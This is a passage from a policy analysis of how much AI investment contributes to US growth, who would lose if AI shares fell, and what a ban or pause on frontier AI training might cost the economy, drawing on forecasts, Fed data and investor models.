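Subtracting every imported chip can understate AI's contribution to growth. If a company buys a $10 chip from Taiwan for its data centre, statisticians should add $10 to investment and subtract $10 for the import, leaving GDP unchanged. If they record the full import but only $6 of the investment, measured GDP falls by $4, even though US production has not fallen. Goldman Sachs says that business investment statistics do undercount semiconductors. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that in November Goldman forecast that AI investment would add 0.6 points to growth in 2027 if semiconductors are included, and only 0.2 points if they are not. Morningstar raised its estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 points to correct a similar fault. Its analysts also think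 that estimates of zero leave out buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and the AI services that the national accounts treat as investment.

Software may matter even more. Soto and colleagues found that it was one of the two largest positive contributors, and Knightley assumes that AI caused most of the increase in software spending. But Klein observed that business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace. If companies would have bought that software anyway, both estimates include growth that has little to do with AI. Knightley himself suspects a small overestimate, but Klein's observation suggests that it could be large, so a third of growth looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

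Percentages of growth are also confusing because they jump when growth is weak. The economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to figures charted in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The Federal Reserve staff's 0.14 points would be 70% of that, though it is one of the smallest contributions in the table. Knightley mentions that the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that technology and software investment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Others get far lower figures by subtracting imports. The 92% is a real calculation, but it covers only six months and does not measure how much growth the country would have lost without AI.

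AI investment most likely added 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, since the estimates from Politano, Pantheon and Morningstar all fall in that range using official data. The evidence for 2026 is less settled. Capital Economics, another forecasting firm, told CBS News that it expected a boost of about 0.3 points, the same as in 2025. That is less than half what the Federal Reserve staff found for the first quarter.

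### The newest official figures

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published on 25 November. BEA, which compiles the national accounts, had estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% a month earlier. It raised the figure mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had first estimated.

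AI evidently contributed to this. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that the first estimate showed spending on information processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4%. Imports also rose faster than in the second quarter. Discussing the same estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton called AI investment "gangbuster" but its net contribution more modest, because companies had imported so much of the equipment. He attributed most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories, goods that businesses have produced but not yet sold.

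The estimates in the table all predate the 4.3% figure. The official release does not show that AI investment caused the faster growth, though a politician could truthfully say that growth nearly doubled while AI investment rose sharply.

### Where the money is spent

Builders depend on AI more than the national growth figures suggest. Knightley found that construction spending was still growing only for data centres and electricity generation. High mortgage rates have held back housing, and semiconductor factory construction has declined since a federal subsidy programme wound down. Contractors who have moved their crews from houses to data centres have good reason to fear a ban.

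A project that is negligible for the national economy can also be important to the place that gets it. Suppose a company builds a $20 billion data centre over four years and spends 30% of the money locally, or $1.5 billion a year. US output is about $32 trillion a year, going by Apollo's calculation, so the project adds about 0.005% to it. In a state that produces $300 billion a year, it adds 0.5%. The average congressional district produces about $74 billion (US output divided by 435), so the project would add about 2% there. The real local share may be lower, because contractors bring in materials and workers from other states.

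Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre developments in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, according to Fitzgerald, and will start leasing one in 2028 and the other in 2029. In northern Virginia, a new data centre can wait years to connect to the electricity grid, Key4biz reports, so some developers in the United States plan to build their own power supply. Companies that build and run power plants therefore also have an interest in AI investment.

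The official accounts don't directly measure how much a state's economy depends on AI. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports output by state, but the state figures, like the national ones, spread AI across construction, equipment and software. Without a direct measure, a senator is likely to judge by the projects that developers make sure she knows about.

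But local spending does not guarantee local support. CBS News describes widespread opposition to data centres, and the economists and investors it cites expect the Democrats' victories in the midterms to make building them slower and more expensive. A representative whose constituents want the data centre stopped has less to fear from voting for a ban than you would expect from the $20 billion alone. The construction jobs also end when the building is finished, unless the company starts another.

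### Growth without the boom

Klein's figures allow a rough estimate of the direct loss to the economy if the whole boom reversed. Spending would fall from 2.5% of GDP to its old average of 1.3%, a drop of 1.2% of GDP. Domestic output would fall by about 0.4% if 70% of the cancelled equipment and construction would have come from abroad, or by 0.6% if half would have. If this all happened in one year, it would take 0.4 to 0.6 points off that year's growth, and an economy growing at its 2025 rate of 2.2% would still grow by more than 1.5%. Capital Economics gets a proportionally similar result for a milder case, in which a 10% annual fall in AI spending takes about 0.1 points off growth.

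The calculation leaves out software and power plants. It also ignores indirect effects, such as laid-off construction workers spending less or finding work on other projects. Some might find work quickly, because AI has been competing with other industries for the same workers. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* says that businesses in several parts of the country can't find enough construction workers, and that the building of structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Morningstar says the Federal Reserve may have kept interest rates higher because of the AI boom, in which case the boom has partly displaced other growth.

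The national accounts give little support to the claim that the United States would be in recession without AI investment. The claim looks most plausible for the fourth quarter of 2025, when the economy grew at a rate of 0.2%. Without AI spending and the imports bought to fill data centres, it would still have grown, though by less than 0.1%. Subtracting only the Federal Reserve staff's estimate of 0.75 points for AI spending gives a contraction of 0.55%, but that calculation still deducts those imports from GDP.

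It is also too strong to say that AI investment adds nothing to growth. Goldman Sachs's estimate of "basically zero" was for a single year, and the bank now forecasts a positive contribution for 2027. A legislator could reasonably expect growth to fall by a few tenths of a percentage point if AI investment stopped rising, and by somewhat more if it collapsed.

A claim about business investment is much better supported than either. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that the largest companies with a positive view of AI accounted for all of the 2025 growth in capital and research spending among publicly traded firms. A government that watches investment rather than GDP would therefore see that a few companies' decisions determine whether it rises or falls, which gives those companies the kind of leverage that Block and Lindblom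 described.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that a slowdown in AI could hurt growth more by reducing consumer spending than through the direct loss of investment, because higher-income Americans have been spending more as their AI shares have risen.

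## Who would lose money if AI shares fell?

The richest tenth of American households would lose most of the money, because they own most of the shares. But more than half of American families own some shares, usually through a retirement account, and many of them never decided to invest in AI.

### Index funds and pensions

The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, weights each company by its market value. At the end of 2025, the seven technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of it. The AI-linked share was above 40% in wider counts that include other chipmakers and suppliers of power and equipment to data centres. AI shares then led the market's rise until October 2026 and its fall in November, so 40% is still a reasonable round figure, though people disagree about which companies to count.

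If AI shares make up 40% of the index, a 25% fall in their price takes 10% off the index even if no other share moves. The S&P 500 fell by about that much this autumn, when a 3.7% drop on 20 November left it more than 10% below its 6 October record, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Nvidia fell 13.8% that day, the optical products maker Corning fell 10.9%, and the energy company Bloom Energy fell 15.3%.

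An index fund buys shares in every company in an index, in proportion to each company's weight. When AI-linked companies make up 40% of the index, the fund puts $40 of every $100 into them, regardless of what its customers think of AI. Many American employers put their workers' retirement savings into such funds unless the workers choose otherwise. Suppose a nurse has $100,000 in her retirement account, including $60,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. She has $24,000 in AI-linked shares and would lose $7,200 if they fell by 30%.

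British employers enrol most workers in a pension automatically, and the default funds usually hold shares from around the world, with American shares the largest part. In the euro area, US technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares that various non-bank financial firms hold, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on a European Central Bank (ECB) review.

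Some pensions instead promise a fixed income. A retired teacher with one would receive the same amount after a crash, but her state or employer would have to make up the fund's losses, so even taxpayers who own no shares could end up paying.

New share listings are adding to this exposure. Anthropic listed on 19 November and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Once an index includes a company, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares. Realtid reports that ECB staff expect US listings to raise about $212 billion this year, up from $44 billion in 2025, and that the bank warned that large listings can shift risk to less informed buyers, including small savers.

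### Which voters own the shares

Federal Reserve data show that the wealthiest 10% of households own nearly 90% of the shares and investment funds that households hold, while the bottom half own about 1%. These figures leave out workplace retirement plans, so they understate what the middle class has at stake. A 2022 Federal Reserve survey that included those plans found that 58% of families owned shares in some form, though most owned far less than the nurse does.

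If AI shares fell, many people would therefore lose a little money and a few would lose a lot. Those with the most to lose are also more likely to vote, donate to campaigns and know their representative personally. Older voters, who also turn out in large numbers, have had longer to save and have less time to recover from a loss. A politician whose voters are mostly young or poor could support a ban with little fear that those voters would lose savings, though they might still lose work.

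### How falling shares reduce spending

The wealth effect is the extra spending by households whose shares or homes have risen in value. Suppose a couple near retirement has $1 million in shares, including $400,000 in AI-linked companies. AI shares rise by 25%, so the couple gains $100,000. They don't sell anything, but they feel able to save less of their salaries and spend an extra $2,200 a year, mostly in restaurants. The restaurants hire more staff, who then spend their wages.

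If AI shares then stay level, the couple keeps spending the extra $2,200, but that spending, like level capex, no longer adds to growth. If the shares fall back to where they started, the couple cuts the $2,200 and a waiter may lose his job. He would lose more relative to his income than the couple, even though he owned no shares.

The couple spends 2.2 cents of each dollar gained, based on an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that Edwards (2026) reports in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*. Pantheon calculated that households' holdings of the Magnificent Seven rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025, and estimated from past patterns that this raised consumer spending by 0.4% and added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so 0.4% is about $84 billion, or 2.2 cents per dollar of the $3.8 trillion gain. Pantheon also credited capex with nearly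 a fifth of growth, and concluded that capex and the extra consumer spending together accounted for about a third.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, gives a higher figure in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*. It estimates that capex and the consumption encouraged by rising shares together account for more than a percentage point of growth. It considers this wealth effect more important than the capex, and leaves open how much of the capex goes on imports.

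Econbrowser reports that Bigot and Espic (2026) attribute about half of 2025's consumption growth to rising wealth, and that they estimated separate wealth effects for high- and low-income households.

| Estimate | Period | Contribution to GDP growth | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon | Fourth quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier | About 0.7 points of 2.2% | Capex (0.4) and gains on seven technology shares (0.3) |
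| EPI | Recent growth | More than 1 point | Capex and the wealth effect of the AI share boom |
| Bigot and Espic | 2025 | About 0.7 points (half of 2% consumption growth) | The rise in household wealth, without capex |

Bigot and Espic's estimate of the wealth effect implies almost the same spending per dollar of added wealth as Pantheon's. Real household wealth rose by 5% in 2025, or about $9 trillion, and half of that year's consumption growth was about $210 billion, which works out at 2.3 cents per dollar. Bigot and Espic's total effect is more than twice as large as Pantheon's mainly because they count wealth of every kind, including gains that had nothing to do with AI. Pantheon's 0.3 points is therefore the better guide to what AI shares contributed, though it includes Apple and Tesla and leaves out chipmakers such as Broadcom. EPI's total is hard to reach from these figures unless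 most of the capex stayed in the United States.

In all such estimates, the effect of share gains on spending is also hard to isolate, because shares tend to rise when people expect a strong economy, and people who expect a strong economy spend more anyway. Past patterns may be a poor guide if the latest gains went mostly to people too rich to change what they buy.

Economic growth could slow even without a crash in share prices. Econbrowser calculates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be roughly enough to keep wealth flat.

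The same arithmetic can test the claim that lost consumption would hurt growth more than lost investment. Section 3 put the direct loss from a complete reversal of the data-centre boom at 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP. If households cut spending by 2.2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, they would have to lose between $6 trillion and $9 trillion for the fall in spending to match that. This would require a severe fall in AI shares, but technology shares fell much further after 2000.

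### What lenders have at stake

Shareholders expect some risk, but many people who lent money for data centres thought they were making a safe investment. Companies issued about $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing in 2026 up to October, five times as much as in the whole of 2023 (Federal Reserve November stability report, cited in Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Such borrowing now makes up nearly a third of new debt from non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% three years ago. Funds that track the bond market buy this debt automatically, so someone with savings in these funds may own AI bonds as well as AI shares.

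Publicly traded debt of this kind exceeds $1.1 trillion, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report. That figure excludes private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), which is harder to measure.

The largest companies have also made promises that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. Lenders might give a developer $10 billion to build a data centre because a company such as Microsoft has signed a 15-year lease, and the rent will repay the loan. If demand for AI then collapses, Microsoft still owes the rent. A chipmaker might guarantee to a customer's lender that the customer's chips will be worth $60 million in four years. If they then sell for $20 million, the chipmaker owes the lender the other $40 million.

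Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said the seven largest AI companies would have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of 2026 and that their other obligations could exceed $3 trillion. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes him at length. The ECB's estimate is above $4 trillion. Barr's figure is the most the companies could owe, and it includes rent and electricity that they would use and pay for in a normal year. Neither his figure nor the ECB's is a forecast of losses.

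Chipmakers and hyperscalers have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips or rent computing from the same investors. Barr said these sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. A fall in Nvidia's shares could therefore leave its customers short of money, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

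The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). That total overstates the banks' exposure to AI, because utilities have many other customers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that a fall in AI asset prices would not materially harm euro-area banks directly, but could hurt them through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

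Barr was also less worried about direct losses on AI debt than about hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares. A fund with $100 million of its own money and $300 million of loans can hold $400 million in shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $40 million, which leaves it with $360 million in shares and $60 million of its own money. If its lenders limit its shareholdings to four times its own money, it must sell $120 million of shares to get down to $240 million. When many funds do this together, they push prices down further and have to sell again.

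A data centre's owner can repay its loans as long as its tenant keeps earning money from existing AI products. Lenders, like shareholders, would therefore have much less to fear from a ban that left those products alone.

### How losses would reach legislators

American legislators have previously reversed a decision after a market fall. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later, the House passed an amended version. Members had heard from constituents whose retirement savings were shrinking and from businesses that feared their banks would stop lending. This is a clear example of structural power, but the members faced a possible collapse of the banking system, which nobody expects a ban on superintelligence alone to cause.

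A fall in tax receipts would put pressure on state politicians sooner than on Congress. People pay capital gains tax when they sell shares at a profit, and technology workers pay income tax on shares they receive as part of their pay. California relies on its highest earners for much of its income tax, so a fall in AI shares would leave it short of revenue. Most states must balance their budgets, so their legislators would have to cut services or raise taxes, while Congress could borrow.

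Some members of Congress would lose money. The 2012 STOCK Act requires them to disclose their share trades but does not stop them from owning shares in AI companies. A member with $500,000 in Nvidia shares has a financial reason to oppose a ban. As with donations, though, her vote alone would not show that the money had influenced her.

The November fall gives some early evidence of how legislators react. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists several reasons investors had to sell: the Federal Reserve's interest rate rise in September, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and the victories of Democrats who had promised tougher regulation and slower data-centre construction. If structural power worked quickly, those Democrats should have begun reassuring investors. Instead, Senator Adam Schiff of California, the state with perhaps the most to lose, published an article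 on 19 November saying that no AI company was too big to fail. But shares rebounded the following Monday, so Democrats have not yet had to hold that position through a long fall.

### The resolution against a bailout

According to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), Schiff plans to introduce a Senate version of a House resolution that opposes emergency loans, injections of capital and large departure payments for executives if AI companies become insolvent. The House resolution would direct help to workers, retirees and low-income communities instead. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced it on 29 October with 11 other House Democrats.

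The draft resolution quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* compares the AI boom with the housing bubble that led to the 2008 crisis. It also covers financial institutions that fail because of AI losses, and it rules out "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money. The resolution is not binding, so even if the House adopted it, a later Congress could still vote for a rescue. No one in government is publicly proposing one, and HR NEWS (2026) describes the bailout as a warning rather than a proposal.

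The idea has some appeal on the right. The Townhall opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urged Republicans to adopt the same rule, arguing that investors who expect no rescue will look harder at what they buy. Those investors would also have more reason to oppose a ban, since they would bear any losses themselves.

The government can also help companies without giving them money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that it already does so by exempting some data-centre debt from financial rules and moving to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. They call this a covert bailout, which stretches the term, since governments also loosen rules for industries that aren't in trouble.

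The resolution's sponsors face a harder problem because the retirees they want to protect own shares in the companies they would refuse to rescue. If AI shares fell by 30%, letting the companies fail would not restore the $7,200 the nurse would lose. Congress could compensate her directly, but it would have to decide whether to also compensate the couple with $1 million in shares, who would have lost $120,000.

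## How much would a ban cost the economy, and does waiting raise the cost?

A ban that stopped companies from training better AI models but let them keep selling existing ones might cost the United States about 1% of its output in the first year or two and cut share prices by a fifth to a third. The larger cost would be the growth lost in later years, and economists disagree enormously about its size. Published estimates cover pauses, slowdowns and market crashes, so any figure for a permanent ban involves some guesswork.

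### One investor's model of a pause

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled a two-year international pause because he was worried about his own shares and wanted to predict how hard people would fight one. In his scenario, an international agency restricts large data centres from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. Companies keep running existing models, and cheaper computing attracts more inference customers, which makes up for some of the lost spending on training.

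His median estimate is that the S&P 500 falls by 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | $4.50 trillion (56%) | $3.96 trillion (50%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | $7.51 trillion (34%) | $5.23 trillion (24%) |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | $2.07 trillion (69%) | $1.92 trillion (64%) |
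| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.74 trillion (44%) | $1.36 trillion (34%) |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | $4.20 trillion (12%) | $0.2 trillion (1%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.02 trillion (27.8%) | $12.69 trillion (17.6%) |

The headline figure is the total loss divided by the total value, or $20 trillion out of $72 trillion. About a fifth of the loss falls on companies outside the AI business, because McCluskey expects investors to panic briefly and those who bought shares with borrowed money to sell whatever they can. If non-AI shares held their value, the index would fall by 22%. McCluskey counts AI companies as 51% of the total value, while section 4 used 40%. At 40%, the same average percentage losses for each group would lower the index by 24%, or by 17% if non-AI shares held their value. The nurse from section 4, with $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund, would lose about $16,700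 on McCluskey's median estimate and still be down about $10,600 a year later.

These losses are large partly because McCluskey assumes that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue would reach $200 trillion, more than six times the current output of the United States. He describes the growth path more as what markets would predict in 2028 than as his own forecast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. McCluskey's program also prints an "implied" loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than 11 times the combined value of every company in the table, so the sector losses can't follow directly from his revenue forecasts.

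He calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary" and shows what happens to the S&P 500 when he changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| How fast computing would grow if demand were unlimited | 24.1% | 30.8% |
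| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| How much easily automated work remains | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| How long the pause lasts (one year or four) | 27.5% | 29.6% |

In McCluskey's model, the length of the pause hardly changes how markets react, because he assumes that regulation holds AI progress to half its unrestricted speed after the pause ends, and investors react to those later years too. If he is right, a legislator who wants to calm the markets would do more by making clear what companies may do after a pause than by shortening it. Entering a longer pause would not give the cost of a permanent ban, because training always resumes in the model.

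McCluskey also assumes that shares are not in a bubble before the pause. If they are, some of the fall would have happened anyway, though voters would probably blame the ban for all of it. A ban that followed a crash would also destroy less wealth than one that caused it, and Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscaler shares were already 27% below their peak in November 2026.

This is one investor's model, and he has interests on both sides. About a third of his net worth was in the memory-chip maker Micron when he published it. He has also donated to a group that advises legislators on AI, and expects to support a pause once it is politically feasible.

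Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. On 14 September, the next trading day, an index of chip shares fell by 5.9%, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each rose by 2% or more, and the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. The S&P 500's fall was small partly because investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Trump had dismissed the idea, and they expected the race with China to continue. If the news made McCluskey's pause just two percentage points more likely, his model would imply a fall of about 0.6%, close to what happened. But it would also imply a fall for the hyperscalers. Investors apparently thought those companies would stay very profitable even if AI investment slowed, so his estimate of a 34% loss for them may be too high.

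Falling share prices would also reduce output through the wealth effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute estimates that households hold about $40 trillion in shares and cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose, close to the estimates in section 4. A fall of 27.8% would cost households $11 trillion and cut their spending by about $220 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. Adding the direct loss from a complete reversal of the data-centre boom, estimated in section 3 at 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP, brings the total to between 1.1% and 1.3%. If all of this came in one year, an economy growing at 2.2% would slow to about 1%. Bad loans and job losses could make the slowdown worse, and lower interest rates could make it milder.

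### Where the workers and money would go

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) objects to this kind of calculation in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He calls it partial equilibrium thinking, which means changing one thing and holding the rest of the economy fixed. People subtract data centres' large share of recent growth and conclude that growth would have been much lower without them. But the money, electricity and electricians would have been used elsewhere. An earlier post on his site Slow Boring, *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*, applied the same reasoning to 2025.

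This argument depends heavily on interest rates. When technology companies borrow heavily to build data centres, they raise borrowing costs for everyone else. If they stop, housebuilders can borrow more cheaply, buyers can afford larger mortgages, and some of the electricians go back to wiring houses. Krugman points out in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* that heavy business investment kept interest rates relatively high in the 1990s. McCluskey also allows for this effect. He expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, and in his model the rest of the S&P 500 recovers almost completely within a year.

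Some evidence suggests that AI has displaced other investment. In *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025), Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research says the boom could slow other sectors. The Minneapolis Fed notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018, despite the surge in data centres. If AI spending had simply added to other investment, that share should have risen, though other investment could have weakened for unrelated reasons.

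The economist Jason Furman told Fortune (2025) that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have helped other sectors make up about half of its contribution to growth. He now puts that contribution at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Half of that is 0.3 to 0.35 points, close to the 0.3 points that Capital Economics expects a pullback in AI investment to take off US growth.

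Yglesias's argument is more convincing over five years than over one. An electrician can change building sites in a week, but a housebuilder needs land and permits before the electrician has a house to wire. Because the United States imports so much of its data-centre equipment, a lot of the idle capacity would be in Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories. Companies would still owe rent on the long leases described in section 4, a risk that an analyst at the bank Swissquote raised in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

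Economists disagree about whether such a reversal would cause a recession. Krugman thinks that a burst AI bubble almost certainly would, and that unemployment would stay high for years afterwards. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics thinks a recession is unlikely, because developers would finish projects already under way if customers kept buying AI services. These forecasts partly describe different events. In a burst bubble, investors discover that AI can't earn enough to repay them. After a ban on training, customers would still want the existing models, which is closer to the case Capital Economics describes. But a ban could lead to the bust Krugman describes if companies can repay their debts only by selling much better models.

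The government could soften either kind of downturn. The Federal Reserve has more room to cut interest rates than it had after 2008, since the yield on ten-year government bonds passed 5% in September. But energy prices were pushing up inflation then, which may make the Fed slower to cut. Congress could send people money or pay for public construction. Krugman predicted in a discussion on 12 November that it would do neither if a bust came within two years, because the White House and Congress would be unable to agree. Furman was less sure, since Trump had spent freely during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus cheques. Their colleague Jared Bernstein noted that the budget deficit already exceeds 6% of GDP. Stimulus would be easier to pass with a planned ban than after a sudden crash, because a majority large enough to pass the ban could put the spending in the same law.

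Moving workers and capital to other uses doesn't replace what AI would have produced. If an electrician wires a house instead of a data centre, GDP may hardly change that year. But if the data centre would have trained a system that doubled the pace of medical research, the country loses that extra research.

### What the law forbids

A ban that covered only superintelligence would take no product off the market. Companies could keep training larger models until one came close to the legal limit, and investors would lose only the profits they had hoped to make beyond it. The cost would rise as the industry approached that limit, because developers can't know before a training run exactly what the finished model will be able to do, and cautious ones would stop short of the limit.

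A ban might give up a great deal of growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents replace human workers and copy themselves. In 1,000 simulations up to 2045, growth averaged 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, and the agent economy ended up about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme runs raised the average for agents, whose median was 4.6%. Sytsma's agents need only match people, and a narrow ban on superintelligence would still allow some of them, so the gap overstates the cost of that ban. He also assumes that the agents are safe, which is the point in dispute.

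A halt to frontier training would hurt chipmakers most. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts said current models could go on serving customers, and Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth. In McCluskey's model, the S&P 500 falls by 22% if a quarter of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training, and by 31% if four-fifths of it does. If every developer had to stop, each could save the money it spends on training without falling behind the others, though customers might pay less for a model that never improved.

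Limits on inference would cost far more because they would cut off revenue. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly by selling the use of models it had already trained. Businesses that had reorganised their work around those models would also lose access to them. The precursor rules in the Sanders–Casar bill might limit inference in this way.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) explains why legislators may not be free to choose between restricting training and restricting inference: the choice depends on when they act. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but can run the finished model on a few. Until a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government can watch the few places large enough to train one and leave inference alone. Once one exists, the government also has to watch small clusters that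 could run a copy. Deleting the model doesn't remove that need, because no one can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. As a last resort, governments might switch the chips off, and the economy would lose ordinary uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.

### Whether waiting makes a ban more expensive

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argues that a pause on AI will become harder to justify the longer it lasts. In simple growth models, he says, AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth at least tenfold. AI would then be responsible for nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology itself. This is his reply to advocates of a pause, who often say that they support technology and economic growth and make an exception only for AI. He compares pausing AI today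 to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many, though most later progress came to depend on it.

Part of his argument holds even without such explosive growth. If AI raised growth from 2% a year to 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, it would account for more than half of all growth. At 30% growth, it would account for over nine-tenths. But he assumes that a ban would remove the source of this growth, while a law that left existing models running would prevent only further improvements in AI. Those models could keep raising output for years as businesses learned to use them.

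McCluskey expects robotics to continue almost unaffected by a pause, because he thinks AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy. That may be optimistic, because developers train robots partly in simulations that need a lot of computing, so a rule that limited large data centres could also slow progress in robotics.

Waiting to ban superintelligence would reduce the total growth a country gives up, provided nothing terrible happens first. A country that bans it in 2027 gives up whatever growth it would have brought from then on, while one that waits until 2035 keeps eight more years of gains. Sytsma estimates that getting self-copying agents a year earlier would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, so each year of restraint is expensive from the start. But waiting would also make the ban more disruptive when it arrives, because by 2035 voters might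 be giving up part of their income, whereas in 2027 they would be giving up products they had never used.

Peter Barnett accepts that this cost grows but, unlike Matthew Barnett, wants governments to act while restraint still costs little. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. Society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, is "difficult" to reverse, while the political influence of AI companies is "reversible". He expects each of these two to worsen the other's effects.

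The ratings are his judgement, with no measurements to support them, but they are plausible. A new Congress can ignore lobbyists who swayed the last one. A hospital that has replaced half its administrators with AI can't easily rehire them, and its patients will oppose anyone who threatens the new system. If he is right, the industry's election spending is a smaller obstacle to a ban in the long run than the economy's dependence on AI. He acknowledges that dependence could also turn voters against AI if they come to associate it with losing their jobs.

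Waiting also brings more organizations under a ban. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates he cites. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, it would take about 10²³ in four years at the slower rate. The legal threshold would have to fall too, so the ban would cover universities and small firms that it would not affect today, giving them reason to oppose it. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict research into better methods, which would have its own costs.

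A pause that starts too late can even raise the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a simulation in which each advance in capability carries some risk, as does each month a developer holds a model at its current level. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, because the early model is fairly safe to hold and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later gets through the dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability, because the developer spends the year holding a dangerous model.

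This result depends on the assumption that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises more steeply than that, the rapid catch-up could add to the risk. A permanent ban avoids the catch-up unless a later legislature repeals it, in which case developers might have years of accumulated chips to use at once.

### Weighing the cost against a catastrophe

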